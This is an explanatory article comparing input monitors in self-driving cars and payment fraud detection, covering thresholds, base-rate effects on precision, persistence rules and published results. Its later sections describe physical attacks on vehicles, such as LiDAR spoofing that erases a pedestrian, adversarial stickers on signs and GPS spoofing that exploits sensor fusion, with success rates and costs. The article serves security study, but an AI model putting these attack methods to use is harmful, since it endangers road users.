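# Input monitoring in autonomous vehicles and payment fraud detection: how manipulated sensor data and fraudulent transactions are flagged, and what happens next

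## What does it mean to monitor the inputs of a vehicle or a payment system?

An input monitor is a component that checks incoming data for signs of manipulation or fraud, before or while the main system acts on them. Self-driving vehicles and payment systems both use such monitors because they have to act within moments on outside data, which someone may gain by falsifying. A thief may enter a stolen card number on a shop's website. An attacker may broadcast counterfeit satellite signals so that a vehicle miscalculates its position. Security researchers use the term spoofing for feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real. If the monitor raises an alarm, the vehicle may slow down or stop, and the bank may decline the payment, delay it or ask the customer to confirm it.

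### From the sensors to the wheels

A self-driving car carries several kinds of sensor because each has weaknesses that another can cover. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes the main outward-facing sensors. Cameras give the most detail, and the car's software relies on them to tell a pedestrian from a signpost, but glare and bad weather spoil their images and they measure distance only indirectly. LiDAR measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and returns a cloud of points, but fog, rain and light-absorbing surfaces weaken its signal. Radar works in the dark and in most weather and also measures speed, but radio waves that bounce off several surfaces can produce false detections called ghost objects. The car also tracks its own position with a GNSS receiver, which uses GPS or other satellite positioning systems,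 and its acceleration and rotation with an inertial measurement unit.

These data then pass through a chain of software modules. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, describes this chain. Perception finds and classifies objects. Localisation works out where the car is, typically by matching satellite or camera data against a detailed map, since the car must know its lane and not just its street. Tracking follows each object over time, prediction estimates where it will go, planning picks a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. Along the way, sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of position or surroundings. Some newer designs, which the survey leaves out, replace most of this chain with a single neural network and probably give a monitor fewer places to check.

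False sensor data cause physical harm only if they get through every stage of the vehicle's processing. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who fires laser pulses into a LiDAR to fake a car ahead. The detector must accept the false points as a vehicle. When fusion combines the LiDAR and camera data, the camera's view of an empty road must not override the false detection. The phantom must then persist over enough frames for the tracker to keep it, and it must appear close enough for the vehicle to brake. Prediction can help the attacker by turning a moving phantom at middle distance into a forecast collision. A monitor could detect a problem at any of these steps.

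### From the payer to the issuer

A card payment starts when the payer presents a card at a till or types its details into a website. The shop passes the request to its bank or payment processor, which sends it over a card network to the issuer, the bank that gave the payer the card. The issuer checks that the account is open and has enough money or credit, weighs the risk of fraud, and returns an approval or a refusal, usually within a couple of seconds. The money moves later. A bank transfer has fewer steps, because the payer instructs their own bank and that bank decides whether to send the money. Where transfers are instant, the recipient can spend the money almost at once, so the sending bank has little time to reverse that decision.

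A payment request contains little more than an amount, a time, an account and a recipient. Most of the evidence of fraud comes from comparing it with other data, such as the customer's past purchases or the device and location the order came from. The shop, the card network and the card issuer can each run a monitor, but they have different data. The shop knows what is in the basket, for example, while the issuer knows the customer's habits across all shops. Visa, which runs one of the largest card networks and sells fraud-detection tools, describes monitoring before, during and after the purchase. Software looks for bots and invented identities beforehand, scores the payment for fraud risk at checkout, and examines refund requests and disputes afterwards. Monitoring after the purchase is too late to refuse the payment, but disputes reveal many frauds.

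### Score, threshold and response

Every input monitor needs a score, a threshold and a response. The score is a number that measures how suspicious an input looks. The threshold is the score above which the monitor raises an alarm, and the response is what the system then does.

For vehicles, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes monitors built on a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary camera images. The network rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so the rebuilding error can serve as the score, and engineers set the threshold during training. For payments, Visa describes a score from 0 for low risk to 99 for high risk. Low-scoring payments go through, while riskier ones require an extra identity check (step-up authentication) or are refused, which amounts to two thresholds on one scale.

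At least for vehicles, researchers have paid less attention to responding to errors than to detecting them. Ferreira and colleagues complain that earlier surveys mostly catalogue detection methods, although a safety monitor also has to trigger a corrective action. Security guidance covers the two more evenly. *Input threats*, a chapter of the AI Exchange guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, lists "anomalous input handling" as a separate control and recommends planning a response to each detection in advance. The options are to do nothing, log an alert for a human to investigate, block the input or switch to "a more conservative operating mode". Vehicle engineers would recognise the last option as a safe mode, a restricted way of operating for a system whose inputs can no longer be trusted. A car that cannot continue even in safe mode has to reach a minimal risk condition, a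 stable, stopped state.

OWASP advises setting the threshold by running the monitor on normal use and choosing a level that produces an acceptable number of false alarms. This method is sensible and requires no examples of attacks, but for that reason it doesn't show how many attacks the monitor will catch.

### What an input monitor is not

People use the word "monitor" for several different safeguards. Ferreira and colleagues sort the external monitors of a perception model by what they check: the model's inputs, the activity of its inner layers, or its outputs. An input monitor on a camera examines the image itself. An output monitor examines what the model concluded, and might flag a pedestrian who appears in one frame and vanishes in the next. Engineers can build an input monitor without changing the model, and keep it when they replace the model. But such a monitor cannot easily predict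 which inputs a particular model will get wrong. In vehicles, the distinction between input and output monitoring is not always clear. For example, comparing the objects that the LiDAR software found with those that the camera software found uses the outputs of two models to judge whether one of the sensors is giving false data.

Input monitoring is also different from making the main model more robust. In adversarial training, for instance, developers add correctly labelled manipulated examples to the training data so that the model learns to classify them correctly. A model trained this way does not flag a misleading patch on a stop sign. If the training worked, it reads the sign correctly despite the patch. OWASP lists robustness under development and the handling of suspicious inputs under operation.

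The two main bodies of guidance differ in emphasis. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) discuss predictive models, which include object detectors and fraud scorers. They see promise in adversarial training and in two methods that give mathematical guarantees of robustness. They are doubtful about detection, citing a result that recognising manipulated examples is as hard as classifying them correctly, and they call knowing when a model is under attack an ongoing challenge. OWASP shares some of this doubt, warning that attackers design many manipulated inputs to look normal, so searches for anomalies will often miss them.

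A draft outline of security controls from NIST (2026) includes automated real-time monitoring for attempts to fool a predictive model, with alerts to staff, and proposes adding input validation and fail-safe procedures. Each organisation would set its own alert thresholds. The worked examples cover equipment maintenance and job applicant screening, and the outline gives no figure for how well a monitor on a car must perform.

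### Counting alarms

Judging a monitor takes at least two numbers. Suppose that one checks 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are manipulated or fraudulent:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated or fraudulent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of attacks or frauds that the monitor flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of honest inputs that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 90 of 135, or about 67%. A true positive rate means little by itself, since a monitor that flagged every input would reach 100%. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but normally lets more attacks through. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all inputs that are attacks. The base rate in the table is 10%, and when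 attacks are much rarer, the same monitor produces mostly false alarms.

The table also takes for granted that someone can sort inputs into honest and manipulated. In both fields that is harder than it looks.

### Manipulated, faulty and unusual data

Sensors can produce bad data without any tampering. Possenti and colleagues group the causes into hardware (dead pixels, a weakening laser), environment (fog, stray reflections), calibration (a camera that has shifted on its mount), software, and combinations of these. Other inputs are accurate but unfamiliar. Ferreira and colleagues give the examples of a dog crossing the road in front of a perception model trained without a category for dogs, and an overturned truck, a known object in a position not in the model's training data. Manipulated data are produced intentionally, as when someone paints black lines on the road so that the software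 detects them as lane markings.

An attack and an ordinary fault can look much the same to a monitor. OWASP points out that unusual input is not always malicious and that attacks can use input that looks normal. Zhang and colleagues grade the errors an attack produces by intensity, and their lowest grade covers errors that nobody could tell from an ordinary fault. Ferreira and colleagues question whether monitors should look for unusual input at all. A model may handle an unusual image correctly and fail on a familiar one, so they would judge a monitor by whether it catches the model's mistakes.

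The cause of bad sensor data seems to matter little for the car's immediate safety. A LiDAR blinded by fog and a LiDAR under attack are both unreliable, and the car may need to slow down in either case. The cause matters more for what happens next. A backup sensor often solves a hardware fault, but an attacker may have prepared for the backup, can choose the worst moment, and can try another method if the first fails. The cause also affects how alarms are counted. An alarm on a fogged sensor is correct if the monitor is meant to find bad data, but a false positive if it is meant to find attacks.

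Payments have the same ambiguity. Visa gives the example of a returning customer who makes several expensive purchases from a new country at three in the morning. This could mean that a criminal has taken over the account or that the customer is on holiday. Other irregularities, such as a mistyped address, are simple faults.

Payment fraud divides further into unauthorised and authorised fraud, which affects what a monitor can detect. Unauthorised fraud is a payment made without the account holder's consent, for example with stolen card details. Authorised fraud, also called a scam payment or authorised push payment fraud, is a payment that the account holder makes after being deceived. In a typical case, a caller poses as the bank's security staff and persuades a customer to move their savings to a "safe" account. Visa reduces fraud detection to the question of whether a transaction is genuine.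 That question suits unauthorised fraud, where the person making the request is not who the data suggest, but it works poorly for authorised fraud. The real customer is using their own phone and can pass every identity check, and nothing in the payment request need be false. The customer holds a false belief about the recipient, which the bank can at best infer.

### Where the two fields differ

A bank can refuse any payment, and in most cases this leaves the customer and the shop roughly where they were before. Some refusals are false declines, meaning honest payments refused as suspected fraud. Visa cites a projection that these will cost more than $264 billion worldwide by 2027, though it sells fraud tools and so has reason to favour a large figure. A car at speed can't simply refuse to act. It must keep steering while the monitor checks its sensor data, and it may have to steer using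 the sensors under suspicion. A sudden stop in a traffic lane is itself dangerous. Ferreira and colleagues note that a car that braked to a halt for every object it sensed would be too cautious to be useful.

Payment systems also have far more examples of real attacks to learn from than vehicles do. Visa's network handles more than 310 billion transactions a year, so even a very small fraud rate produces many confirmed cases, although confirmation often comes only when a customer disputes a charge weeks later. For vehicles, the record of real attacks is thin. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that software misread as speed limits and cars that swerved towards oncoming lanes, but their prominent examples of attacks on models in actual use come from face recognition, phishing detection and malware detection. In one of these, a face-recognition service that US states used to check benefit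 claims recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in half a year, which suggests that such attempts are common when success brings money.

Few sensor attacks on cars are on record, perhaps because few people have tried them or because some attempts were mistaken for ordinary sensor faults. Either way, developers of vehicle monitors mostly have to create their own test cases. Possenti and colleagues, for example, released software that injects 94 kinds of artificial fault into camera, LiDAR and radar recordings and labels every affected frame, and researchers who study attacks stage them in simulation or on test vehicles. As a result, a vehicle monitor's true positive rate usually measures how often it catches attacks that researchers thought of and could reproduce, whereas a bank can check its monitor against fraud committed last month.

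## How accurate must a monitor be when almost every input is honest?

In the table of 1,000 inputs, one input in ten was manipulated or fraudulent, and about two out of three of the monitor's alarms were correct. If only one input in a thousand were manipulated or fraudulent, fewer than two out of a hundred of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

Bayes' rule gives the exact relation. Write b for the base rate, t for the true positive rate and f for the false positive rate. Then:

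precision = (b × t) / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

The top of the fraction is the share of all inputs that are both fraudulent and flagged, and the bottom is the share flagged for any reason. When b is tiny, the false positive rate is multiplied by almost 1 and the true positive rate by almost 0. For half of the alarms to be correct, f has to be about as small as b × t.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this to computer security. It starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

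The security example is a small computer network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and has two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so 2 in 100,000 records come from an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would still be genuine. But at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be genuine even if the detector caught every intrusion, and Axelsson expected that people would stop paying attention to them. The required false positive rate depends on the attack frequency, which was an assumption because real figures were hard to get. If intrusions were ten times as common, a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would be low enough.

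Axelsson worried about a human who learns to ignore alarms, but an automatic system keeps responding to them. A car programmed to brake at every alarm will brake at the thousandth false one, so passengers and other drivers bear the consequences of false alarms, as honest customers do in payments.

### A million payments

In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 payments, 1,000 are fraudulent. A monitor with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 800 of the frauds and 9,990 of the 999,000 honest payments. Its precision is 800 out of 10,790, or 7.4%, so it flags about 12 honest payments for each fraud it catches.

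Even if the monitor flagged all 1,000 frauds, precision would rise only to 9.1%. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08% for half of the alarms to be correct at the original catch rate.

Whether 7.4% is acceptable depends on how the bank responds to a flagged payment. Stopping one fraud may justify sending twelve text messages asking customers to confirm a purchase, but not refusing twelve payments. Banks can set the threshold by weighing the fraud prevented against the disruption to customers.

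### How common payment fraud is

Official fraud rates are lower than the one in this example. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB), counts 17.06 million fraudulent card payments in 2024, out of 111.05 billion payments with cards issued in the European Economic Area (the EU and a few neighbours). About 1 in 6,500 was therefore fraudulent. The table gives the report's fraud rates, and its last two columns apply the rates by number of payments to the invented monitor.

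| Type of payment | Fraud by count | Fraud by value | Precision at 80% true and 1% false positives | False positive rate at which half the alarms are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All card payments | 0.015% | 0.033% | 1.2% | 0.012% |
| Remote card payments, mostly online | 0.068% | 0.091% | 5.2% | 0.054% |
| Card payments in person | 0.003% | 0.007% | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| Credit transfers | 0.002% | 0.001% | 0.2% | 0.002% |

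Precision depends on the fraud rate by count, because a monitor flags individual payments. The rate by value measures the share of money that is in fraudulent payments. For cards, the rate by value is higher than the rate by count, since the average fraudulent payment was €76 and the average card payment was about €36. For credit transfers it is lower, since the average fraudulent transfer was €2,155 and the average transfer overall was €5,370.

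Fraud can become more common per payment while taking a smaller share of the money. Over the three years to 2024, the number of fraudulent instant transfers in the EU countries with full data grew by 175%, while the number of all instant transfers grew by 98%. The value of the fraudulent transfers grew by 59%, while the value of all instant transfers grew by 74%.

An average also hides large differences between groups of payments. By value, card fraud was about 17 times as common when the other party was outside the European Economic Area as in domestic payments. By number of payments, the fraud rate ranged from 0.004% in Poland and Latvia to 0.034% in France. An alarm on an online purchase from a distant shop is therefore more likely to be correct than an alarm with the same score on a payment at the local supermarket. A bank that judged its monitor by overall precision alone would miss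 this difference.

These rates probably understate how common fraud is among the payments a monitor checks. The EBA's *Guidelines on reporting requirements for fraud data under Article 96(6) PSD2* (2018) tell payment providers to report only payments that went through, not frauds they blocked. If monitors stopped four out of five attempts (another invented figure), a rate of 0.015% among completed card payments would mean about 0.075% among attempted ones, and the example monitor's precision would be nearly 6% instead of 1.2%. The rates also omit fraud that nobody notices. The 2025 report warns of incomplete and misclassified data, and of later revisions.

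Newer figures for the euro area suggest a similar level of fraud. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026) reports about nine million fraudulent transactions, worth €1.9 billion, in the second half of 2025. Banque de France's *Payments statistics* reports 83.5 billion non-cash payments, worth €117.8 trillion, in the same half-year. These figures give fraud rates of about 0.011% by count and 0.002% by value, though the two sources may not cover exactly the same payments.

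The base rate can also change quickly. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that 12 in 100,000 instant transfers in Italy were fraudulent in the second half of 2025, a rate that had fallen by 53% in a year. When the fraud rate halves, the precision of an unchanged monitor roughly halves too. A bank that tracked only precision might conclude that its monitor was getting worse.

### 36,000 frames an hour

No comparable attack rate exists for vehicles. European payment providers must by law report fraud, usually every six months, whereas few sensor attacks on cars are on record. The attacks that Zhang and colleagues reviewed come from research papers, so counting them would measure how active researchers are. It is also unclear whether a rate should be per hour, per kilometre or per vehicle, since all three are defensible.

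Engineers can count a monitor's false alarms per hour of driving. A sensor that delivers 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 0.01% of honest frames. That rate would be very good for a payment monitor, but in a car it means 3.6 false alarms an hour, or about one every 17 minutes.

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, also depends on the attack rate, which has to be guessed. If a car met one attack in 10,000 hours of driving, an invented figure that may be far too high for an ordinary car, there would be 36,000 false alarms for each attack. For half of the alarms to be correct, the monitor could raise only about one false alarm in 360 million frames.

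### Three alarms in a row

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma in network security, which is that acting on every signal is expensive when attackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. Vehicle monitors often use a persistence rule, which confirms an alarm only after several suspicious frames in a row.

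If errors in successive frames are independent, the chance that three given frames are all wrongly flagged is 0.01% cubed, or one in a trillion. At 36,000 frames an hour, the car would have a false alarm about once in 28 million hours.

Real errors are not independent. *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review of sensor simulation, describes models that estimate a sensor's error at one moment from its error the moment before, and others that reproduce errors with long-term correlations. *PEM* (2023), a model of perception errors for virtual tests, traces these errors to factors such as an object's distance, colour and material, and whether something else partly hides it. A dark car that reflects little laser light will still reflect little a tenth of a second later, so the error it causes can recur. Both works deal with errors in perceiving the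 road, but a monitor that reads the same sensors presumably makes errors for many of the same reasons.

Even moderate correlation between frames removes most of the benefit of requiring three flagged frames in a row. Suppose the monitor still flags 0.01% of honest frames, but each false alarm has a 50% chance of continuing into the next frame. The 3.6 flagged frames an hour form about 1.8 separate episodes, and a quarter of those last three frames or more. The car has a confirmed false alarm roughly every two hours, compared with one every 28 million hours if false alarms were independent.

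A persistence rule also delays detection. The delay is at least 0.2 seconds, the time two further frames take at 10 frames a second. A car at 60 km/h travels about 3.3 metres in that time. If the monitor flags each manipulated frame with a probability of 80%, and its misses are independent, it needs 1.25 frames on average for a first alarm but almost 4.8 for three in a row. The rule then adds an average delay of about 0.35 seconds, or nearly 6 metres. It misses any attack that lasts only one or two frames, although the vehicle's own tracking software would often reject a phantom car that brief.

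*High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) describes a detector that combines a persistence rule with a running total. The detector compares the movement implied by successive satellite positions with the movement measured by the car's other sensors. It confirms an alarm only when the estimated probability of spoofing stays above a threshold for a set number of time steps. The researchers choose the threshold and the number of steps using validation data.

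The running total is one of the inputs to that estimate. At each step, the detector takes the disagreement between the two movements, subtracts the normal level and a tolerance margin, and adds the result to the part of the earlier total it has kept. The total cannot fall below zero. A single spike fades, but a small disagreement that persists builds up. This helps the detector catch an attacker who shifts the position gradually, even if no single step looks alarming. The problem of correlation remains, because an honest sensor error that lasts long enough also builds up.

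### What a test with no false alarms can show

Some tests of monitors end with a false positive rate of 0%. How much that proves depends on the number of trials. If the true false positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n independent honest inputs is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible:

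p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact formula for medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular harm. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended a shorter version of the formula to surgeons who reported operations without complications. They credit it to Hanley and limit its use to samples of more than 30 cases.

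A monitor that raises no false alarms in 1,000 independent trials could still have a false positive rate as high as 0.3%. At 36,000 frames an hour, that would be 108 false alarms an hour. Even after a full hour without a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 3 an hour. Showing that a car's monitor raises fewer than one false alarm per 10,000 hours would take 30,000 hours without one. Banks can collect enough test data much more easily. To show that a monitor wrongly flags fewer than 0.012% of honest payments, a bank needs about 25,000 of them without a false alarm, and a large bank processes that many very quickly.

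The bound also depends on the frames being independent. If the 36,000 frames come from 20 short drives, each on one road in one kind of weather, and errors within a drive mostly occur together, the test is closer to 20 trials than to 36,000. Twenty drives without a false alarm are still consistent with false alarms on up to 14% of drives. Frames recorded in sunshine also give no bound for snow, however many there are.

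Small samples make the true positive rate uncertain in the same way. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports how fast a detector responded in one continuous recording, and rightly treats the result as illustrative. The recording contains only two moments at which spoofing begins. By the formula above, catching both would be compatible with a true positive rate as low as 22%.

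### Per frame, per object, per trip, per payment

Published error rates often share a percent sign and little else. The same 0.01% means very different things depending on what the monitor checks. The 20 objects per frame and the 20-minute trips here are invented:

| 0.01% of what? | Result |
|---|---|
| Objects, with 20 in each frame | 72 false alarms an hour |
| Frames, at 10 a second | 3.6 false alarms an hour |
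| Trips of 20 minutes | One false alarm in about 3,300 hours |
| Payments | 100 false alarms per million honest payments |

Converting a per-frame false-alarm rate into a per-trip rate requires knowing how errors cluster. If errors were independent across frames, a monitor with a 0.01% false-alarm rate per frame would raise at least one false alarm on 70% of the 20-minute trips. If the errors came in long runs, far fewer trips would have a false alarm, but each of those trips would have more flagged frames. Clustering also matters for missed objects. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall share of time the car detected the vehicle ahead.

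Summary scores have a related weakness. Sabir and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.9932 on their first dataset. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random spoofed time step above a random honest one, so it does not depend on the base rate of spoofing. They also report an AUPRC of 0.9843, which averages precision over many thresholds and so depends on how much spoofing the test recordings contain. The AUPRC would be lower on ordinary roads, where spoofing is presumably much rarer.

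A detector with a low false alarm rate per check can have a much higher rate per run. *Spoofing-Resilient LiDAR-GPS Factor Graph Localization with Chimera Authentication* (2023) set its GPS spoofing detector to a false alarm rate of 0.1% per check. With one check a second for 180 seconds, independent errors would produce at least one false alarm in 16.5% of runs. The real share would probably be lower, because each check uses the last ten seconds of data. Consecutive checks therefore share most of their data, so false alarms come in clusters.

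For this design, the rate per run is more useful. After a single alarm, the system discards GPS and navigates by LiDAR alone until the next authentication message. These messages arrive every three minutes and show whether the signals were genuine. One false alarm early in a run can therefore leave the car without satellite positioning for almost three minutes.

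## How can a vehicle's sensors be deceived, and how realistic is it?

A sensor attack can make a car's software detect an object that isn't there, miss one that is, miscalculate the car's position, or misread a sign or lane marking. Researchers have demonstrated all four effects, but mostly against a single sensor or piece of software. The table lists the main attacks covered by Zhang and colleagues, grouped by effect.

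| Effect | How it can arise | What the car may do |
|---|---|---|
| False object | Fake LiDAR points or radar echoes, or an image that the camera software takes for a vehicle | Brake, or stop and stay stopped |
| Hidden object | Interference that erases LiDAR points, or a pattern or shape that the detector misses | Hit the object |
| Shifted position | Counterfeit satellite signals, or interference with LiDAR or camera positioning | Drift out of its lane or off the road |
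| Altered sign or marking | Stickers on a sign, or false markings on the road | Break a traffic rule or leave its lane |

A few attacks fit none of these groups. Sound waves can disturb the sensors that measure the car's motion, some inputs slow the perception software until it reacts too late, and another driver can move in a way that misleads the prediction software.

### Which errors reach the wheels

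For each attack in the 121 papers they examined, Zhang and colleagues drew a graph that runs from the manipulated sensor through the software to a physical effect such as a collision. They graded each error on properties including how precisely the attacker controls it and how continuously it lasts from frame to frame. The error must meet a condition at each link in the graph to get further. For example, an attack that works on fewer than 90% of frames cannot get the top grade for continuity, although object tracking may restore that grade by filling in the gaps.

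Two experts graded each attack separately and then settled their differences. Fifteen security researchers checked graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct, but only 53% approved of how the graphs handled uncertainty. The graphs are therefore more reliable for identifying what an attack needs than for estimating how often it would succeed.

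Of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, researchers had tested only 4 against sensor fusion. The success rates of the other 55 are therefore weak evidence of how well they would work on a car that combines camera and LiDAR data. Attacks can still defeat fusion. The review describes physical objects that both camera and LiDAR software missed, and a LiDAR attack that overrode the camera's evidence.

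The phantom must also appear close, and faking an object within 5 metres of a modern LiDAR remains difficult because a real object at that range returns a dense, detailed set of points.

Research systems also tend to be simpler than real ones. In one published attack, small errors about a parked car grew into a false forecast of its movement, but Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, would not forecast a parked car's movement. Even a misread stop sign causes a violation only in some situations, and the review's graph for this attack is based on the assumption that the car has no map data to check the camera against.

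Zhang and colleagues' account of where errors stop spreading doesn't apply to end-to-end driving models, which use a single network and which their survey excludes. Such a model may have no separate tracker to discard a phantom object that appears for only one frame, though it could have learned to ignore one.

### A hidden pedestrian at 60 km/h

Until recently, physical LiDAR attacks on moving vehicles had been carried out only at 5 km/h or less. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), tested them at up to 60 km/h. A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof along a private road while the researchers used a roadside device to try to erase a pedestrian from the point cloud. The attack began with the car up to 110 metres away. For safety, the pedestrian stood two metres to the side of the lane.

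At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian every time at distances from 70 down to 30 metres, and 96% of the time between 30 and 20 metres. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian every time between 40 and 10 metres. A car at that speed needs roughly 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time, so one that first detected a pedestrian in its lane at that distance would probably hit them. Higher speeds did not noticeably weaken the attack. The percentages for each speed come from only four runs, and frames from the same run are far from independent.

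The result was less clear for a second LiDAR, which checks whether returning pulses carry its own timing pattern. Manufacturers added this feature to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other, but it also makes spoofing harder. At 60 km/h, a modified attack hid the pedestrian every time down to 40 metres, but only half the time between 30 and 20 metres. The second figure is hard to interpret because the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at that distance even without an attack.

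A human steered during these runs, which measured what the detector missed. Sato and colleagues also ran a closed-loop trial, in which Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove the car and reacted to the false data. At 5 km/h, the car normally stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable mock car, but drove into it under attack. At 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that didn't exist and stayed there while the attack continued. The false wall depended on an older type of LiDAR with a predictable scan pattern. Many newer models vary their timing, which defeats this attack.

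Nobody has shown the whole sequence, from false data to a crash by a self-driving car, at high speed. Sato and colleagues think the crash would very likely also happen at higher speeds, which seems reasonable for the system they tested but is a weaker inference for commercial fleets. They describe no camera or radar in the closed-loop trial that could have overridden the LiDAR, and they acknowledge that robotaxi companies may have their own countermeasures. Their device also tracked only one LiDAR, on a flat, straight road. They argue that an attacker could use several devices and that sensor fusion is far from a sufficient defence, but they tested neither claim.

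The equipment cost about $12,000 and took considerable engineering effort to build, so a determined group could carry out the attack but a casual vandal could not. The team informed five LiDAR suppliers and eight self-driving companies before publication. According to Sato and colleagues, one car manufacturer asked for more time to investigate, which suggests concern but doesn't show whether its cars were vulnerable.

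### Stickers on stop signs

Attacks on traffic signs are much cheaper, since they may need only a printed sticker. Researchers have also tested them more rigorously on commercial products. Attackers usually cannot inspect a manufacturer's software, so they design the sticker to fool a publicly available model and hope that it also fools the car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on four recent car models from brands popular in the US, reproducing three published methods for hiding stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs.

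The tests covered 30 combinations of car, sign, method and public model, with three runs of each. In 28 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, both involving the stop-sign function of the same car, the attack worked every time. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for attacks used against models other than those they were designed for.

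Success against one product thus poorly predicts success against another. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system. That is compatible with the later result, because two of the attacks also reliably fooled one of Wang and colleagues' four cars.

Part of the explanation may be memory. Three of the four cars remembered a sign that had been visible for just one second, and still remembered it a minute later, until they passed its location. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. A fake sign needs to fool the car only once. If an attack works at any one moment with probability q, and there are n independent moments, then:

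chance of hiding a real sign = qⁿ

chance of showing a fake sign = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If an attack had a 90% chance of working at each of ten moments (both figures are invented), it would hide a real sign only 35% of the time but would almost always succeed with a fake one. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to allow for the system's memory of signs, the success rates of some attacks fell from an apparent 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

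Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. No attack fooled the one car that did not keep stop signs in memory, but two attacks fooled a car that did. Other differences between the commercial software and the public models presumably matter too.

The low success rate also comes from a narrow set of tests. The researchers drove at 5 mph on sunny afternoons on the roof of a car park, and judged success by whether the sign appeared on the driver's display. They tested driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars, whereas a robotaxi may combine the camera with a detailed map. The road tests covered only hiding signs, which the researchers reasoned is harder than creating fake ones.

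### A false position

GPS spoofing can corrupt a vehicle's position estimate even when the vehicle combines GNSS with LiDAR and motion sensors, which many engineers believed would defeat such attacks in practice. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) tested a production-grade fusion system on six recordings of real sensor data, falsifying only the GPS input. In every recording, at least 97% of attacks shifted the estimated position far enough to take a car off the road, and at least 91.3% shifted it far enough to put the car in an oncoming lane.

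The weakness comes from how fusion weighs its sources. Such systems commonly use a Kalman filter, which predicts the car's position and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. In one dimension, the correction is:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The gain, K, lies between 0 and 1, and is high when the filter's prediction is uncertain relative to the measurement. If a false GPS position is 1 metre away from the prediction, a gain of 0.1 moves the estimate by 10 centimetres, and a gain of 0.6 moves it by 60 centimetres. At some moments the gain on GPS is high enough for the false signal to pull the estimate well away from the true position. The filter's outlier check, which is meant to remove bad data, may then reject the correct LiDAR position. Shen and colleagues call this a take-over effect.

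They traced the effect mainly to uncertainty in the LiDAR position and in the filter's own estimate. *The Ghost Navigator* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the review, adds the car's motion as a cause. Acceleration increased the filter's reliance on GPS, and faster cruising led to larger sideways errors. On one recorded dataset, an attack that accounted for motion succeeded in 82% of off-road attempts and 73.5% of wrong-way attempts, compared with 59.5% and 45.5% for the 2020 method.

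The drop in the older method's success rate, from at least 97% to 59.5%, shows how much these figures depend on test conditions. The 2025 comparison started attacks at random points on the route and added errors to the attacker's measurements. But those position errors were still small, with a standard deviation of about 6 centimetres, and three times that in the harshest test. Zhang and colleagues' review reports that real GNSS spoofing is often precise only to about a metre. An off-road attack counted as successful once the position estimate had shifted sideways by about 0.9 metres, so an error of that size could matter a great deal.

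A recording also cannot show how a car would respond, so the 2025 team tried the attack on a real vehicle running Apollo, at speeds of up to about 14 km/h. The vehicle struck the kerb. Legal restrictions prevented the team from broadcasting counterfeit signals, so they simulated the GPS errors. The trial shows that false positions can steer this vehicle off course, but not that an attacker could make a satellite receiver produce such positions in traffic.

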